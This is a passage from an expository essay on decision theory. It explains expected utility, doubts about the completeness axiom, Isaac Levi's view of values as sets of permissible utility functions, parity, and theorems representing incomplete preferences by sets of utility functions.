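# Sets of permissible utility functions: how they represent an agent's values and what it is to be committed to one

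## Utility functions, lotteries and the completeness assumption

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, especially when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. In the standard form, expected utility theory, a rational agent has one utility function, which assigns real numbers to the possible results of its choices, with higher numbers for the results it prefers. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a rival view, on which an agent's values take the form of a set of utility functions. Each function in the set is permissible, meaning that the agent has not ruled it out for evaluating options, and none is more the agent's real utility function than the others. This view changes which choices count as rational, particularly when they involve risk. It also raises the question of whether people and artificial agents can be committed to such a set when it is not explicitly represented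 in their brains or code.

The two views share most of their formal framework but differ on one axiom, completeness, which requires an agent to have a definite attitude to every pair of options.

### Lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is a result that might follow from a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most authors now take an outcome to include every fact about the agent's situation that matters to her. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Any option with uncertain results counts as a lottery if the agent can assign probabilities to them, and a certain outcome is a lottery with only one possible result.

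The basic attitude in the theory is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers L to M (L ≽ M) when they find L at least as choiceworthy as M. The theory defines the other two attitudes in terms of this one. The agent strictly prefers L to M (L ≻ M) when L ≽ M but not M ≽ L, and is indifferent between them (L ~ M) when L ≽ M and M ≽ L.

The expected utility of a lottery is an average of the utilities of its outcomes, with the probabilities as weights. For a lottery L that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

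EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

In *Decision Theory*, Thoma describes an agent deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. The agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the boat is seaworthy. A year aboard has a utility of 200 for her without storm damage and 20 with it, while life as usual in her home town has a utility of 100. The expected utility of living on the boat is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than that of staying at home, so expected utility theory requires her to prefer the boat.

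An agent can choose as expected utility theory requires without calculating expected utilities. Thoma distinguishes using the theory to guide deliberation from using it as a standard for judging choices, and an action can meet that standard even if the agent chose it by habit or by a rule of thumb.

### The four axioms and the theorem

In their 1944 book on game theory, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how numbers like 200 and 20 can be derived from preferences alone. They put four conditions on an agent's preferences among lotteries, given here in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's form. In these conditions, pL + (1 − p)N stands for the lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.

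- Completeness: for all L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Independence: for all L, M and N and every p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then for some p from 0 to 1, M ~ pL + (1 − p)N. Some chance of the better option, with the worse one as the alternative, exactly balances the option in the middle. Someone who gave eternal life infinite value would violate this axiom.

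Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

The proof constructs utilities from the agent's attitudes to risk. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. By completeness and transitivity, one of them, b, is at least as good as all the rest, and another, w, is at least as bad; assume that the agent strictly prefers b to w. For any outcome x, continuity guarantees a probability at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble that yields b with that probability and w otherwise. We define the utility of x as that probability. By independence, we can then replace every outcome in any lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single gamble between b and w. The overall chance of b in that gamble is the lottery's expected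 utility. Since independence also implies that a higher chance of b is better, the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

### What the numbers mean

The choice of 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst was arbitrary. The person with the boat could use her original numbers or the second scale below, which comes from the first by subtracting 20 and dividing by 180.

| | First scale | Second scale |
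|---|---|---|
| Year aboard, no damage | 200 | 1 |
| Life as usual | 100 | 4/9 |
| Year aboard, storm damage | 20 | 0 |
| Expected utility of living aboard | 110 | 1/2 |
| Expected utility of staying at home | 100 | 4/9 |

Both scales rank the boat higher, and they agree about every other lottery over these outcomes. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Decision theorists call this uniqueness up to a positive affine transformation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which multiplies the reading by 9/5 and adds 32 but doesn't change the temperature being measured.

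So some statements about utility describe the agent and some describe only the scale. A year aboard without damage has twice the utility of life at home on the first scale and two and a quarter times as much on the second, so "twice as good" means nothing here. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The step up from life at home to the undamaged year is 5/4 the size of the step up from the damaged year to life at home. This ratio determines how much risk she will accept. She prefers the boat if the chance that it is seaworthy is above 4/9 and prefers to stay if it is below.

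When two different utility functions are added, the ranking of the options can depend on the units chosen. Suppose that one function gives living aboard an expected utility of 110 and staying at home 100, while a second, v, gives them 50 and 55. Living aboard then has the higher total, by 160 to 155. But v multiplied by ten represents exactly the same preferences as v, and using it instead gives staying at home the higher total, by 650 to 610. The preferences behind v don't determine which unit to use. Adding or averaging the functions therefore requires some further reason for treating a unit on one scale as worth so many units on the other, whether the functions belong to two people or are two ways in which one person might evaluate her options.

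### What completeness adds

The continuity axiom in the list above already assumes a point of exact indifference, which makes it hard to see what completeness contributes. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) uses a version from Herstein and Milnor that does not mention indifference. The chance that the boat is seaworthy can vary from 0 to 1. On this version, the chances at which living aboard is at least as good as staying at home form a set that includes its own endpoints, and so do the chances at which staying is at least as good as living aboard. If the agent's preferences are complete, every chance belongs to at least one of these sets. Two such sets cannot cover the whole interval from 0 to 1 without sharing a point, and she is indifferent at that point, which in her case is 4/9.

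Without completeness, the sets need not meet. She might prefer to stay at any chance up to 0.35 and prefer the boat at any chance from 0.6 upwards, while at the chances in between she neither has a preference nor is indifferent. Completeness reduces this gap to a single number.

Completeness requires an agent to have a rate of exchange between every pair of goods, whatever she already has. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. When someone offers her four apples for two oranges, she does not find the trade at least as good as keeping what she has, nor does she find keeping what she has at least as good as the trade. Completeness rules this consumer out. It requires her to have a verdict on this trade and every other, for each stock of fruit she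 might hold. Her rate of exchange may change as she gets more apples, but she must always have one. She must also have a verdict on risky trades, such as whether two oranges are worth a 37 per cent chance of ten apples, and whether a 38 per cent chance would make a difference.

This idealisation seems harmless with fruit, but less so in an example of Sartre's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, in which a young man must either stay with his ailing mother or leave to join the Free French. Suppose he would certainly leave if he were sure to help the war effort, and certainly stay if he were sure to be useless. The axioms then commit him to an exact probability of being useful at which he values leaving and staying equally, so that even the slightest increase in that probability would give him a reason to leave.

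### Indifference and incomparability

Two options L and M are incomparable for an agent when neither L ≽ M nor M ≽ L holds. This differs from indifference, though the two are easy to confuse because the agent prefers neither option in either case. A small improvement to one option can distinguish them, because it would make an indifferent agent prefer that option but may leave incomparable options incomparable.

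Suppose someone is choosing between a military career, A, and a career as a priest, B. Let A⁺ be the military career with a slightly higher salary, which she prefers to A. If she is indifferent between A and B, transitivity requires her to prefer A⁺ to B. (A⁺ is at least as good as A, which is at least as good as B, so A⁺ is at least as good as B. If B were also at least as good as A⁺, then A would be too, which contradicts her preference for A⁺ over A.) But if A and B are incomparable, she may well prefer A⁺ to A and still find A⁺ neither better than, worse than, nor equal to B. Many people would recognise this as their own reaction to a choice between careers.

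A single choice does not show which of the two states someone is in, because an indifferent person and an undecided one may both just pick. This was a difficulty for the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory extends the von Neumann–Morgenstern approach to cases where the agent supplies her own probabilities. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) recounts that Savage responded by working with the relation "is not preferred to". Completeness then follows easily, because an agent cannot strictly prefer A to B and also strictly prefer B to A, so at least one of them is not preferred to the other. But in the career case A⁺ is not preferred to B, and B is not preferred to A, yet A⁺ is preferred to A, so "is not preferred to" is not transitive. Anyone who secures completeness by definition in this way has to defend transitivity against the same example.

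### Doubts about the axiom

In the 1953 edition of their book, von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the theory, called it "very dubious" whether treating the completeness axiom as valid was an appropriate idealisation of reality (quoted by McCarthy and colleagues). They also mentioned but did not develop an alternative in which each option gets a list of numbers instead of one.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory in which a utility function still respects all the agent's preferences but no longer indicates where she has none. All the axioms describe real people inaccurately, and a defender can always answer that they describe what people would prefer if they were rational. But Aumann found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Even three basic outcomes give rise to infinitely many lotteries, and it is not obvious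 why a rational person should have a definite preference or be exactly indifferent between each pair. In a passage that *Conditional Preference Orders and their Numerical Representations* (2014) quotes, Aumann adds that some decisions may be too complex for intuition to settle, and that a person might prefer to make no decision in such cases.

Aumann leaves this as a question. *Constructive Decision Theory* reports the usual defence of completeness, which is that people do eventually choose. How well this answers Aumann's question depends on what a preference is. If preferring A to B is just picking A when B is available, then anyone who always picks something comes close to satisfying the axiom, whatever goes on in her mind. If it is judging A to be more choiceworthy, then the young man who finally boards the train for the coast may have made no such judgement, and his being on the train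 is poor evidence that he did. Lederman accordingly treats it as obvious that preferences in this second, psychological sense are sometimes incomplete. This does not yet show that it is rational to have incomplete preferences, and a defender of the axiom can still argue that a fully rational person would make up her mind.

Suppose, though, that Aumann's doubt is sound. The usual approach, as Hill (2016) describes it, is then to drop completeness, keep the other standard axioms, and replace the single utility function with a set of them. The agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Two lotteries are incomparable when some functions in the set give the first a higher expected utility and others give the second a higher one.

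## What a set of permissible utility functions says about an agent

This rule gives an agent's preferences once we have her set of utility functions, but it leaves open what the set describes. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2012), in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, list several kinds of people whom economists have modelled with such sets. Some have incomplete preferences, some are unsure of their own tastes, and some have several "selves" with conflicting preferences. Others have an ordinary utility function that a social planner finds too costly to identify. The mathematics can be the same for all of them, although their situations are quite different. Levi uses a set to describe an agent whose values leave open more than one way of evaluating her options.

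### Ruling out ways of evaluating

Levi begins with an agent's value commitments, which constrain how she may evaluate her options. In *Hard Choices* (1986), these include moral principles, professional obligations, economic interests, political loyalties and personal ideals. A single commitment usually permits more than one evaluation. Suppose Jones owes Smith money and accepts a duty to repay debts. Jones must then rank both paying in cash and paying by cheque above not paying. But the duty neither settles whether cash ranks above cheque nor makes the two equally good, since Jones could rank either first without violating it.

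For Levi, a full evaluation ranks all the options and all lotteries over them, and satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a utility function represents it. That function is permissible if the agent has not ruled out using it to compute expected utilities. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, calls the set of permissible functions the agent's value structure. Standard decision theory covers the special case in which her commitments leave only one ranking. Levi adds that we use a set to represent her values, but she need not do so herself.

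### Law, music or teaching

Suppose a graduate is choosing between careers in law, music and teaching, and has two permissible utility functions. Both reflect everything she cares about, but the first gives more weight to financial security and the second to creative work. The example has two versions, which differ only in the utility of teaching.

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
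| Law | 1 | 0 |
| Music | 0 | 1 |
| Teaching (first version) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Teaching (second version) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, uses the same pattern of numbers for two allied leaders who disagree about a war. One ranks staying first and leaving at once last, the other reverses this, and both rank a phased withdrawal in the middle. Levi calls the middle option "second worst" if both leaders place it less than halfway from their worst option to their best, and "second best" if both place it at least halfway.

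In both versions, the graduate finds every pair of jobs incomparable, because the first function ranks law above teaching and teaching above music, and the second reverses this order. But the versions differ in her attitude to risk. Suppose she could let a fair coin decide between law and music. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 on each function, so both functions rank it above teaching in the first version and below teaching in the second. This difference can't be inferred from how she ranks the three jobs alone. Levi therefore regards a set of utility functions as a more fine-grained description of an agent's values than a preference relation among the options.

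### One utility function that she cannot identify

Levi distinguishes imprecise from indeterminate utilities, although he applies the distinction mainly to probabilities. An agent's utilities are imprecise if she is committed to a single function but is not in a position to identify it. They are indeterminate if she recognises more than one function as permissible, and she may then know perfectly well what she values. A sceptic might say that the graduate's utilities are only imprecise, because the graduate really has one utility function and has not yet worked out what it is. A decision theorist who interviewed an agent with imprecise utilities might eventually discover her function. If her utilities were indeterminate, the theorist could discover at most the set of permissible functions, unless the questions led her to change her values.

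The difference affects how her choices should fit together. Suppose that, in the first version, the graduate chooses teaching when the only alternative is law, and again when the only alternative is music. If only one of the two functions is hers, at least one of these choices was a mistake, because the first function puts law above teaching and the second puts music above it. But if both functions are permissible, each choice was best by one of them, and on Levi's account she has made no mistake.

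Many writers use these words differently. Levi presented the distinction at a conference on "imprecise probabilities" and conceded in a footnote that the title did not follow it. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, uses "imprecise" for roughly what Levi calls indeterminate. The book's example is a college graduate considering medical school who cannot say precisely how attractive life as a physician would be.

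Weirich's theory concerns idealised agents, who know their own minds and can reflect without effort. Even they may lack a precise utility for something if they lack the relevant experience, and further reflection won't give them one. Weirich adds that the indeterminacy is only in the attitude's representation by a single number, not in the attitude itself. Because the theory describes ideal agents, it is no evidence about real graduates, some of whom surely have preferences they haven't yet discovered. But it offers a way to explain the graduate's hesitation without assuming that she is ignorant about herself.

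### Assigning probabilities to the functions

The graduate may be unsure which function is right in the way she might be unsure whether it will rain. She would then assign a probability to each function. Levi argues that this kind of doubt would not leave her with two functions. The argument comes from Savage, who used it against the idea that someone could be unsure of her own probabilities, and Levi extends it to utilities. For the graduate, in the first version, the argument is as follows.

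1. Suppose that the two functions are rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and that she gives each a probability of one half.
2. To evaluate a job, she should average its utilities on the two hypotheses, using these probabilities as weights.
3. Law then has a utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Music also has 0.5, and teaching has 0.4.
4. These numbers make up a third utility function, which she is now committed to using. It makes law and music equally good, although neither of the original functions did.
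5. So she is no longer in suspense between the two original functions, which contradicts the supposition.

Different probabilities would give a different average, and a range of probabilities a range of averages. She acquires a new function unless she is certain of one of the original two.

The average also misdescribes her attitudes. It represents her as indifferent between law and music, so a slightly higher salary in law would be enough to decide between them. Under the original pair of functions, it would not be enough.

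Levi concludes from this that value judgments are neither true nor false, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already said of degrees of belief. If a judgment can be true or false, it should be possible to be uncertain about its truth. When two people hold incompatible factual beliefs and agree that one of them is right, they can both suspend judgment without introducing a third possibility. Suspending judgment between two utility functions does introduce one. Reports of value judgments can still be true or false, such as the report that the graduate has these two permissible functions. But the functions themselves are, in Levi's words, "neither possibly true nor possibly false", and calling them permissible only means that she may use them.

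The second step of the argument requires the two functions to share a scale, but the unit for each is arbitrary. If we multiply the second function by ten, the averages become 0.5 for law, 5 for music and 2.2 for teaching, so law falls from a tie for first place to last.

Savage's original argument did not have this difficulty, because anyone's probabilities for all the possibilities must add up to 1. Levi's two leaders avoid it too, since they agree about the utilities of the outcomes and disagree only about the probabilities. Nothing similar fixes a common scale for the graduate's two utility functions. If she has some reason to treat a unit on one function as equal to some number of units on the other, the argument works whatever that number is, because any mixture of the two functions ranks some lotteries differently from both. But if she has no such rate, there is no average, so she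 could be unsure which function is true without acquiring a third, and the argument fails to show that value judgments lack truth values.

Someone who believes that there are facts about value could resist the argument even if the scale is shared. Suppose a coin is either double-headed or double-tailed, and a gambler thinks that these are equally likely. Her probability for heads is 0.5, but she is still unsure which coin it is. Similarly, the graduate could use the average to choose while still wondering which function gives the jobs' true values. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, want a theory of such uncertainty that also covers agents who give some credence to indeterminate theories of value. They propose that the permissible options are those that maximise expected utility relative to permissible preferences.

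So the argument supports a narrower conclusion than Levi's. If the graduate has not settled how to evaluate the jobs for the purpose of choosing, her condition cannot consist in assigning probabilities to two evaluations on a shared scale, since that would settle the question. This narrower conclusion is enough to distinguish a value structure from a probability distribution over utility functions, and it does not depend on whether value judgments can be true.

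### Vague words, separate goods and groups

The philosopher John Broome explains hard comparisons by vagueness. The word "bald" can be made precise in several ways, and a man with thinning hair may be bald on some of them and not on others. Similarly, law might be the better career on some ways of making "better career" precise, while music is better on others. On every precise meaning, law is better than music, worse than it or equally good, so a defender of vagueness can hold that one of these is true and that it is only indeterminate which. The graduate's pair of functions is similar, but she definitely prefers neither career and is definitely not indifferent between them.

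In a chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Ruth Chang argues that vagueness doesn't explain such cases. We can resolve a vague case by stipulation. If we decide that the man with thinning hair counts as bald, no further question remains. But someone who stipulates that investment banking is a better career than interior design has not answered the question she started with. One reply is that she still feels uneasy because so much is at stake. Chang answers with a primary school teacher who must judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Little depends on the answer, yet declaring one the winner still doesn't settle the matter. This answers the point about stakes, but it won't persuade a reader who thinks the declaration does settle the matter. For the graduate, at least, dropping the second function would change her values, and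 not only how she uses the word "better".

Each permissible function evaluates an option as a whole, so a value structure is different from a list of scores for separate goods. The two can look alike, because we could write the graduate's utilities as pairs, (1, 0) for law and (0, 1) for music, much like the lists of numbers that von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned. But each number in a pair evaluates the whole job, not just its security or its creativity. Suppose that law scores 9 out of 10 for security and 1 for creativity, while a post in the civil service scores 5 and 2. Neither job is better in both respects, so the scores alone would leave them incomparable. But suppose also that every permissible function is a weighted average of the two scores and gives each good between 30 and 70 per cent of the weight. Law is then ahead by 3.4 to 2.9 when security has the least weight and by 6.6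 to 4.1 when it has the most. Every permissible function therefore ranks law higher, so the graduate prefers it.

Finally, the functions in a set might belong to different people, and Levi does use sets this way. For the two leaders to deliberate without begging the question, each must set aside his own view, at least for the sake of argument, and adopt a position on which both evaluations are permissible. The resulting set describes their common ground, and one person could hold the same position alone. But before they do this, each leader has a definite view that conflicts with the other's, whereas the graduate has no definite view to set aside. The leaders may also have claims against each other, such as a claim to an equal say. The graduate would be compromising between utility functions, not people with such claims, so a method that appeals because it treats people fairly would need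 another defence in her case.

### Permissible preferences and parity

Philosophers have used a similar structure to describe the values of things themselves, rather than one agent's attitudes. Chang's best-known example compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Neither seems to be the better artist, and they don't seem equally good either, since a slightly better Mozart would not thereby be better than Michelangelo. Chang argues that they are still comparable. Her argument starts with a sculptor who is clearly worse than both, and therefore comparable with Mozart. The sculptor is then improved in small steps, each in one respect, until he is as good as Michelangelo. If no such step can turn a comparable pair into one that cannot be compared, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Chang concludes that there is a fourth way for two things to compare, which she calls being "on a par".

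The argument is not conclusive. Rabinowicz (2008) points out in *Value Relations* that it is dangerously similar to the ancient puzzle of removing grains from a heap one at a time and never finding the grain that makes the difference. If comparability is vague, it could be lost somewhere along the sequence without any one step being responsible. Rabinowicz therefore does not rely on the argument and instead shows what parity could be. His proposal develops the philosopher Joshua Gert's idea that comparing the values of two things means judging which preferences between them are rational. On this proposal, we consider all permissible preference orderings.

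- One thing is better than another if it comes higher in every permissible ordering.
- Two things are equally good if they are level in every permissible ordering.
- Two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer the first and also permissible to prefer the second.

If both of the graduate's rankings of the jobs are permissible in this sense, law and music are on a par. Rabinowicz uses "incomparable" more narrowly than decision theorists usually do, only for pairs where it would be inappropriate to prefer either option or to be indifferent between them.

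Gert's own, simpler model gave each item a range of permissible strengths of preference, and counted one item as better than another if its whole range was above the other's. Rabinowicz (2011), in *Value Relations*, shows that separate ranges cannot represent some cases. Suppose law⁺ and music⁺ are the same careers with slightly better pay, so that law⁺ is better than law and music⁺ is better than music, but no other pair is ranked. Since law⁺ is not better than music, the bottom of its range can be no higher than the top of music's. The whole range of music⁺ is above the top of music's, so it is also above the bottom of law⁺'s range, which in turn is above the whole range of law. Music⁺ therefore comes out better than law, although we supposed that the two were unranked. The ranges leave out which strength of preference for one item goes with which strength for another. A set of complete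 orderings keeps this information, and so does a set of utility functions. On both of the graduate's functions, law⁺ has a slightly higher utility than law, even though the utility of law ranges from 0 to 1.

Rabinowicz and Levi use "permissible" slightly differently. Rabinowicz asks which preferences are rational for anyone familiar with the items. A lawyer who has always firmly preferred law to music may have a single utility function, but the two careers could still be on a par because the opposite preference would have been equally rational. Levi's permissible functions are those that a particular agent has not ruled out, so the graduate could be undecided between two jobs even if one is better and she hasn't recognized this.

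Rabinowicz has since revised part of the account. The 2008 paper treats preferences as dispositions to choose, which led to a number of objections. *Value relations revisited* (Rabinowicz 2012) answers them with an interpretation Rabinowicz had set out the year before, on which to prefer one thing to another is to favour it to a greater degree.

For Chang, parity is a basic relation between the things themselves, and it explains what we may rationally choose. The graduate may choose either law or music because they are on a par. She may commit herself to some feature of a musician's life and thereby create a new reason to choose it, or she may "drift" into one of the careers for reasons she already had. On Rabinowicz's account, the explanation runs the other way, and law and music are on a par because either preference is permissible. The two accounts can still agree about which pairs are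 on a par.

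## Which preferences a set of utility functions can represent

Levi starts with a set of utility functions and derives the agent's preferences from it. Economists have mostly worked in the opposite direction. They start with preferences that may be incomplete, and ask whether some set of utility functions would produce them. The rule is unanimity in both cases. For a set U of utility functions and any lotteries L and M,

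L ≽ M if and only if EUᵤ(L) ≥ EUᵤ(M) for every u in U,

where EUᵤ(L) is the expected utility of L computed with u. The agent strictly prefers L to M if every function gives L at least as high an expected utility as M and at least one gives it a higher one. She is indifferent if the two come out equal on every function.

Whatever functions are in U, the resulting preferences are transitive and satisfy independence, because each function's ranking by expected utility has both properties. Lederman points out that all representations of this kind imply independence, so anyone who rejects that axiom has to reject the unanimity rule too. The harder question is whether all preferences that satisfy the usual axioms apart from completeness can be produced by some set of utility functions.

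### Aumann's single function

In 1962, Aumann gave conditions under which a single utility function u assigns lottery L a higher expected utility than lottery M whenever the agent strictly prefers L, and the same expected utility whenever she is indifferent. But u also ranks lotteries when she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

In the first version of the graduate's choice, teaching has a utility of 0.4 on both her functions, and the average of the two gives law and music 0.5 each. This average respects all her preferences, since a lottery with higher expected utility on one function and no lower on the other also has higher expected utility on the average. But the average ranks law above teaching, and she does not prefer law to teaching. Someone who knew only the average could not distinguish her from a graduate with complete preferences who was indifferent between law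 and music and preferred both to teaching.

Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, explains that an agent who maximises such a function will never choose a lottery when she prefers another one on offer. But the function does not identify every lottery that she could choose without preferring another. If the graduate maximised the average, she would never take teaching, although she prefers neither law nor music to it.

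In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that one of his original theorems was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if a stronger continuity assumption replaces the original one. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-free utility theory*, credits Aumann with representing preferences by sets of functions, but McCarthy and colleagues describe the 1962 work as a search for a single function, and the theorem about sets came much later.

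### The two-way theorem

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a set of utility functions can represent an agent's preferences exactly, including where she has none. Their theorem keeps transitivity and independence, but replaces completeness with reflexivity, which requires only that L ≽ L for every lottery L. It also uses a new continuity condition: if lotteries L₁, L₂, … approach L, lotteries M₁, M₂, … approach M, and Lₙ ≽ Mₙ for every n, then L ≽ M.

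An agent's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if some set of continuous utility functions produces them by unanimity. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) adds that we can always choose a closed and convex set, which contains all weighted averages and limits of its members.

The continuity condition differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which guaranteed a probability at which the agent is exactly indifferent. The person who prefers to stay at home if the chance of a seaworthy boat is 0.35 or less, and prefers the boat if the chance is 0.6 or more, is not exactly indifferent at any probability. The new condition requires only that a preference hold in the limit. If she finds the boat at least as good as staying at home at chances of 0.61, 0.601, 0.6001 and so on, she must also find it at least as good at 0.6.

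The theorem covers infinite ranges of outcomes, such as all sums of money from nothing to a million pounds. Two lotteries over these sums are close if they give similar chances of similar amounts.

### From preferences to utility functions

The general proof uses functional analysis, but for three jobs we can draw it on paper. Leonetti (2022) says in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* that several later theorems rely on the same strategy.

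We write each lottery as a list of the chances of law, music and teaching, and describe an exchange by subtracting the old list from the new one. Exchanging a guaranteed teaching job for a coin toss between law and music changes these chances by (0.5, 0.5, −1). Independence implies that the graduate's attitude to an exchange depends only on the difference between the two lists. To see why, suppose that lotteries L, M, L′ and M′ satisfy L − M = L′ − M′. Then ½L + ½M′ is the same lottery as ½L′ + ½M.

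1. By independence, L ≽ M exactly when ½L + ½M′ ≽ ½M + ½M′.
2. Since the left-hand side is the same lottery as ½L′ + ½M, this holds exactly when ½L′ + ½M ≽ ½M′ + ½M.
3. By independence again, this holds exactly when L′ ≽ M′.

The size of the difference doesn't matter either, because mixing L and M with a common third lottery shrinks it without changing her preference. Her preference therefore depends only on the direction of the difference.

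Transitivity then implies that the sum of two welcome changes is also welcome. Suppose she finds the changes d and e each at least as good as no change. Let N be the lottery that gives each job a one-third chance. For a small enough positive number s, N + sd and N − se are also lotteries. She finds N + sd at least as good as N, and N at least as good as N − se. By transitivity, she finds N + sd at least as good as N − se. The difference between them is s(d + e), so d + e is also welcome. A set of changes that is closed under addition and positive scaling is called a convex cone.

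Distance east on the paper represents the change in the chance of law, and distance north represents the change in the chance of music. Teaching doesn't need its own axis because its chance is the remainder.

| Exchange | East | North | Gain on first function | Gain on second function | Her attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching for a coin toss between law and music | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Prefers it |
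| Teaching for 60% law, 40% music | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | Prefers it |
| Teaching for 40% law, 60% music | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | Prefers it |
| Teaching for law | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | Incomparable |
| Music for law | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | Incomparable |

The exchanges she welcomes form a wedge pointing north-east, and the exchanges in the second and third rows of the table lie on its edges. The opposite wedge, to the south-west, contains the exchanges she considers worse for her. Exchanges in every other direction are between options that are incomparable for her. If her preferences were complete, the welcome exchanges would fill half the sheet or all of it. In the second version, where teaching has a utility of 0.6, the welcome wedge points south-west, because she now likes to exchange lotteries over law and music for teaching.

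Continuity ensures that the edges belong to the wedge. Without it, a set of utility functions may fail to represent an agent's preferences. Suppose a different graduate always prefers a higher chance of law and uses the chance of music only to break ties. She welcomes any exchange that points even slightly east, and also the one due north, but not the one due south. The only utility function that respects her preferences, apart from its rescalings and constant functions, gives law 1 and both other jobs 0. All of these functions rate music and teaching equally, although she prefers music. Her preferences are complete and quite orderly, but no set of real-valued utility functions represents them.

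The last step is to find the utility functions. If an exchange lies outside a closed wedge, we can draw a straight line through the starting point with the whole wedge on one side, perhaps touching the line, and the excluded exchange strictly on the other. Exchanging teaching for law, which points due east, is one such excluded exchange. The line gives us a utility function. The value of each exchange is its distance from the line, positive on the wedge's side and negative on the other. If we set the utility of teaching at 0, the utility of law is the value of exchanging teaching for law, and the utility of music is the value of exchanging teaching for music. The value of any exchange of M for L is then EU(L) − EU(M).

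This function gives every welcome exchange a value of at least zero and the excluded exchange a negative value. If we collect one such function for each excluded exchange, an exchange is welcome exactly when every function in the collection gives it a value of at least zero, which is the unanimity rule. With more outcomes, the sheet becomes a higher-dimensional space and the lines become flat surfaces called separating hyperplanes. Two lines are enough for the graduate. The one along the lower edge of the wedge is her second function, on which the 60/40 lottery ties with teaching, and the one along the upper edge is her first.

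*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) proves a finite version of the theorem in these geometric terms, as part of a theory that also covers indeterminate probabilities. Nau shows that a short list of preferences can generate a whole cone. For example, the graduate likes the 60/40 and 40/60 lotteries at least as much as teaching, and these two preferences, together with the axioms, imply all her other weak preferences.

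### Different sets, the same preferences

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. An agent's preferences constrain a set of utility functions much less. Suppose we enlarge a set U by including every positive multiple of its members, with any constant added, then every weighted average of the results, and then every limit of those. Leonetti, following Dubra and colleagues, writes the enlarged set as ⟨U⟩. Two sets U and V represent the same preferences exactly when ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩.

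Enlarging U in this way doesn't change the preferences it represents. If every function in U gives L at least as high an expected utility as M, then so does any positive multiple, average or limit of those functions, so adding them never removes a preference. Adding them can't create a preference either, because the original functions are still in the set.

Two sets can produce the same preferences without having any function in common. Let A contain only the graduate's two original functions, and let B contain every weighted average of them with both weights above zero, which excludes the originals. If both functions in A give L at least as high an expected utility as M, every average in B does too. Conversely, suppose every average in B does. As the weight on the first function approaches 1, the averages' expected utilities approach that function's, so it must also give L at least as high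 an expected utility as M. The same argument applies to the second function. A and B therefore produce the same preferences between every pair of lotteries. On the sheet of paper, A consists of the lines along the two edges of the wedge, and B consists of the lines that touch the wedge only at its point.

We don't need an exchange rate between the two functions if we use the whole family of their averages, although taking a single average usually requires one. Multiplying the second function by ten turns the equal-weight average into a different evaluation, equivalent to weights of 1/11 and 10/11 on the original scale, but the family still contains the same evaluations.

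On Levi's account, A and B are different value structures. A graduate with A has ruled out every compromise between her two evaluations, while a graduate with B permits all the compromises but has ruled out the two evaluations themselves. Both would give the same answer to every question of the form "do you prefer L to M?" Choices from larger menus can reveal more than choices between pairs, as Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show for sets of probabilities in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*.

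Preferences between pairs do determine the outer limits of the set. Suppose the graduate came to permit a function that gives law 1, music 0 and teaching 0.5. On this function the 40/60 lottery has an expected utility of only 0.4, so she would no longer prefer it to teaching. Her preferences therefore show that she permits no function outside her range, but they don't settle which functions inside it she permits. They also leave open whether she permits a constant function, which gives all outcomes the same utility. Adding one to A changes no preference between pairs, even though every option is best according to it.

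### Strict preference and the Archimedean axiom

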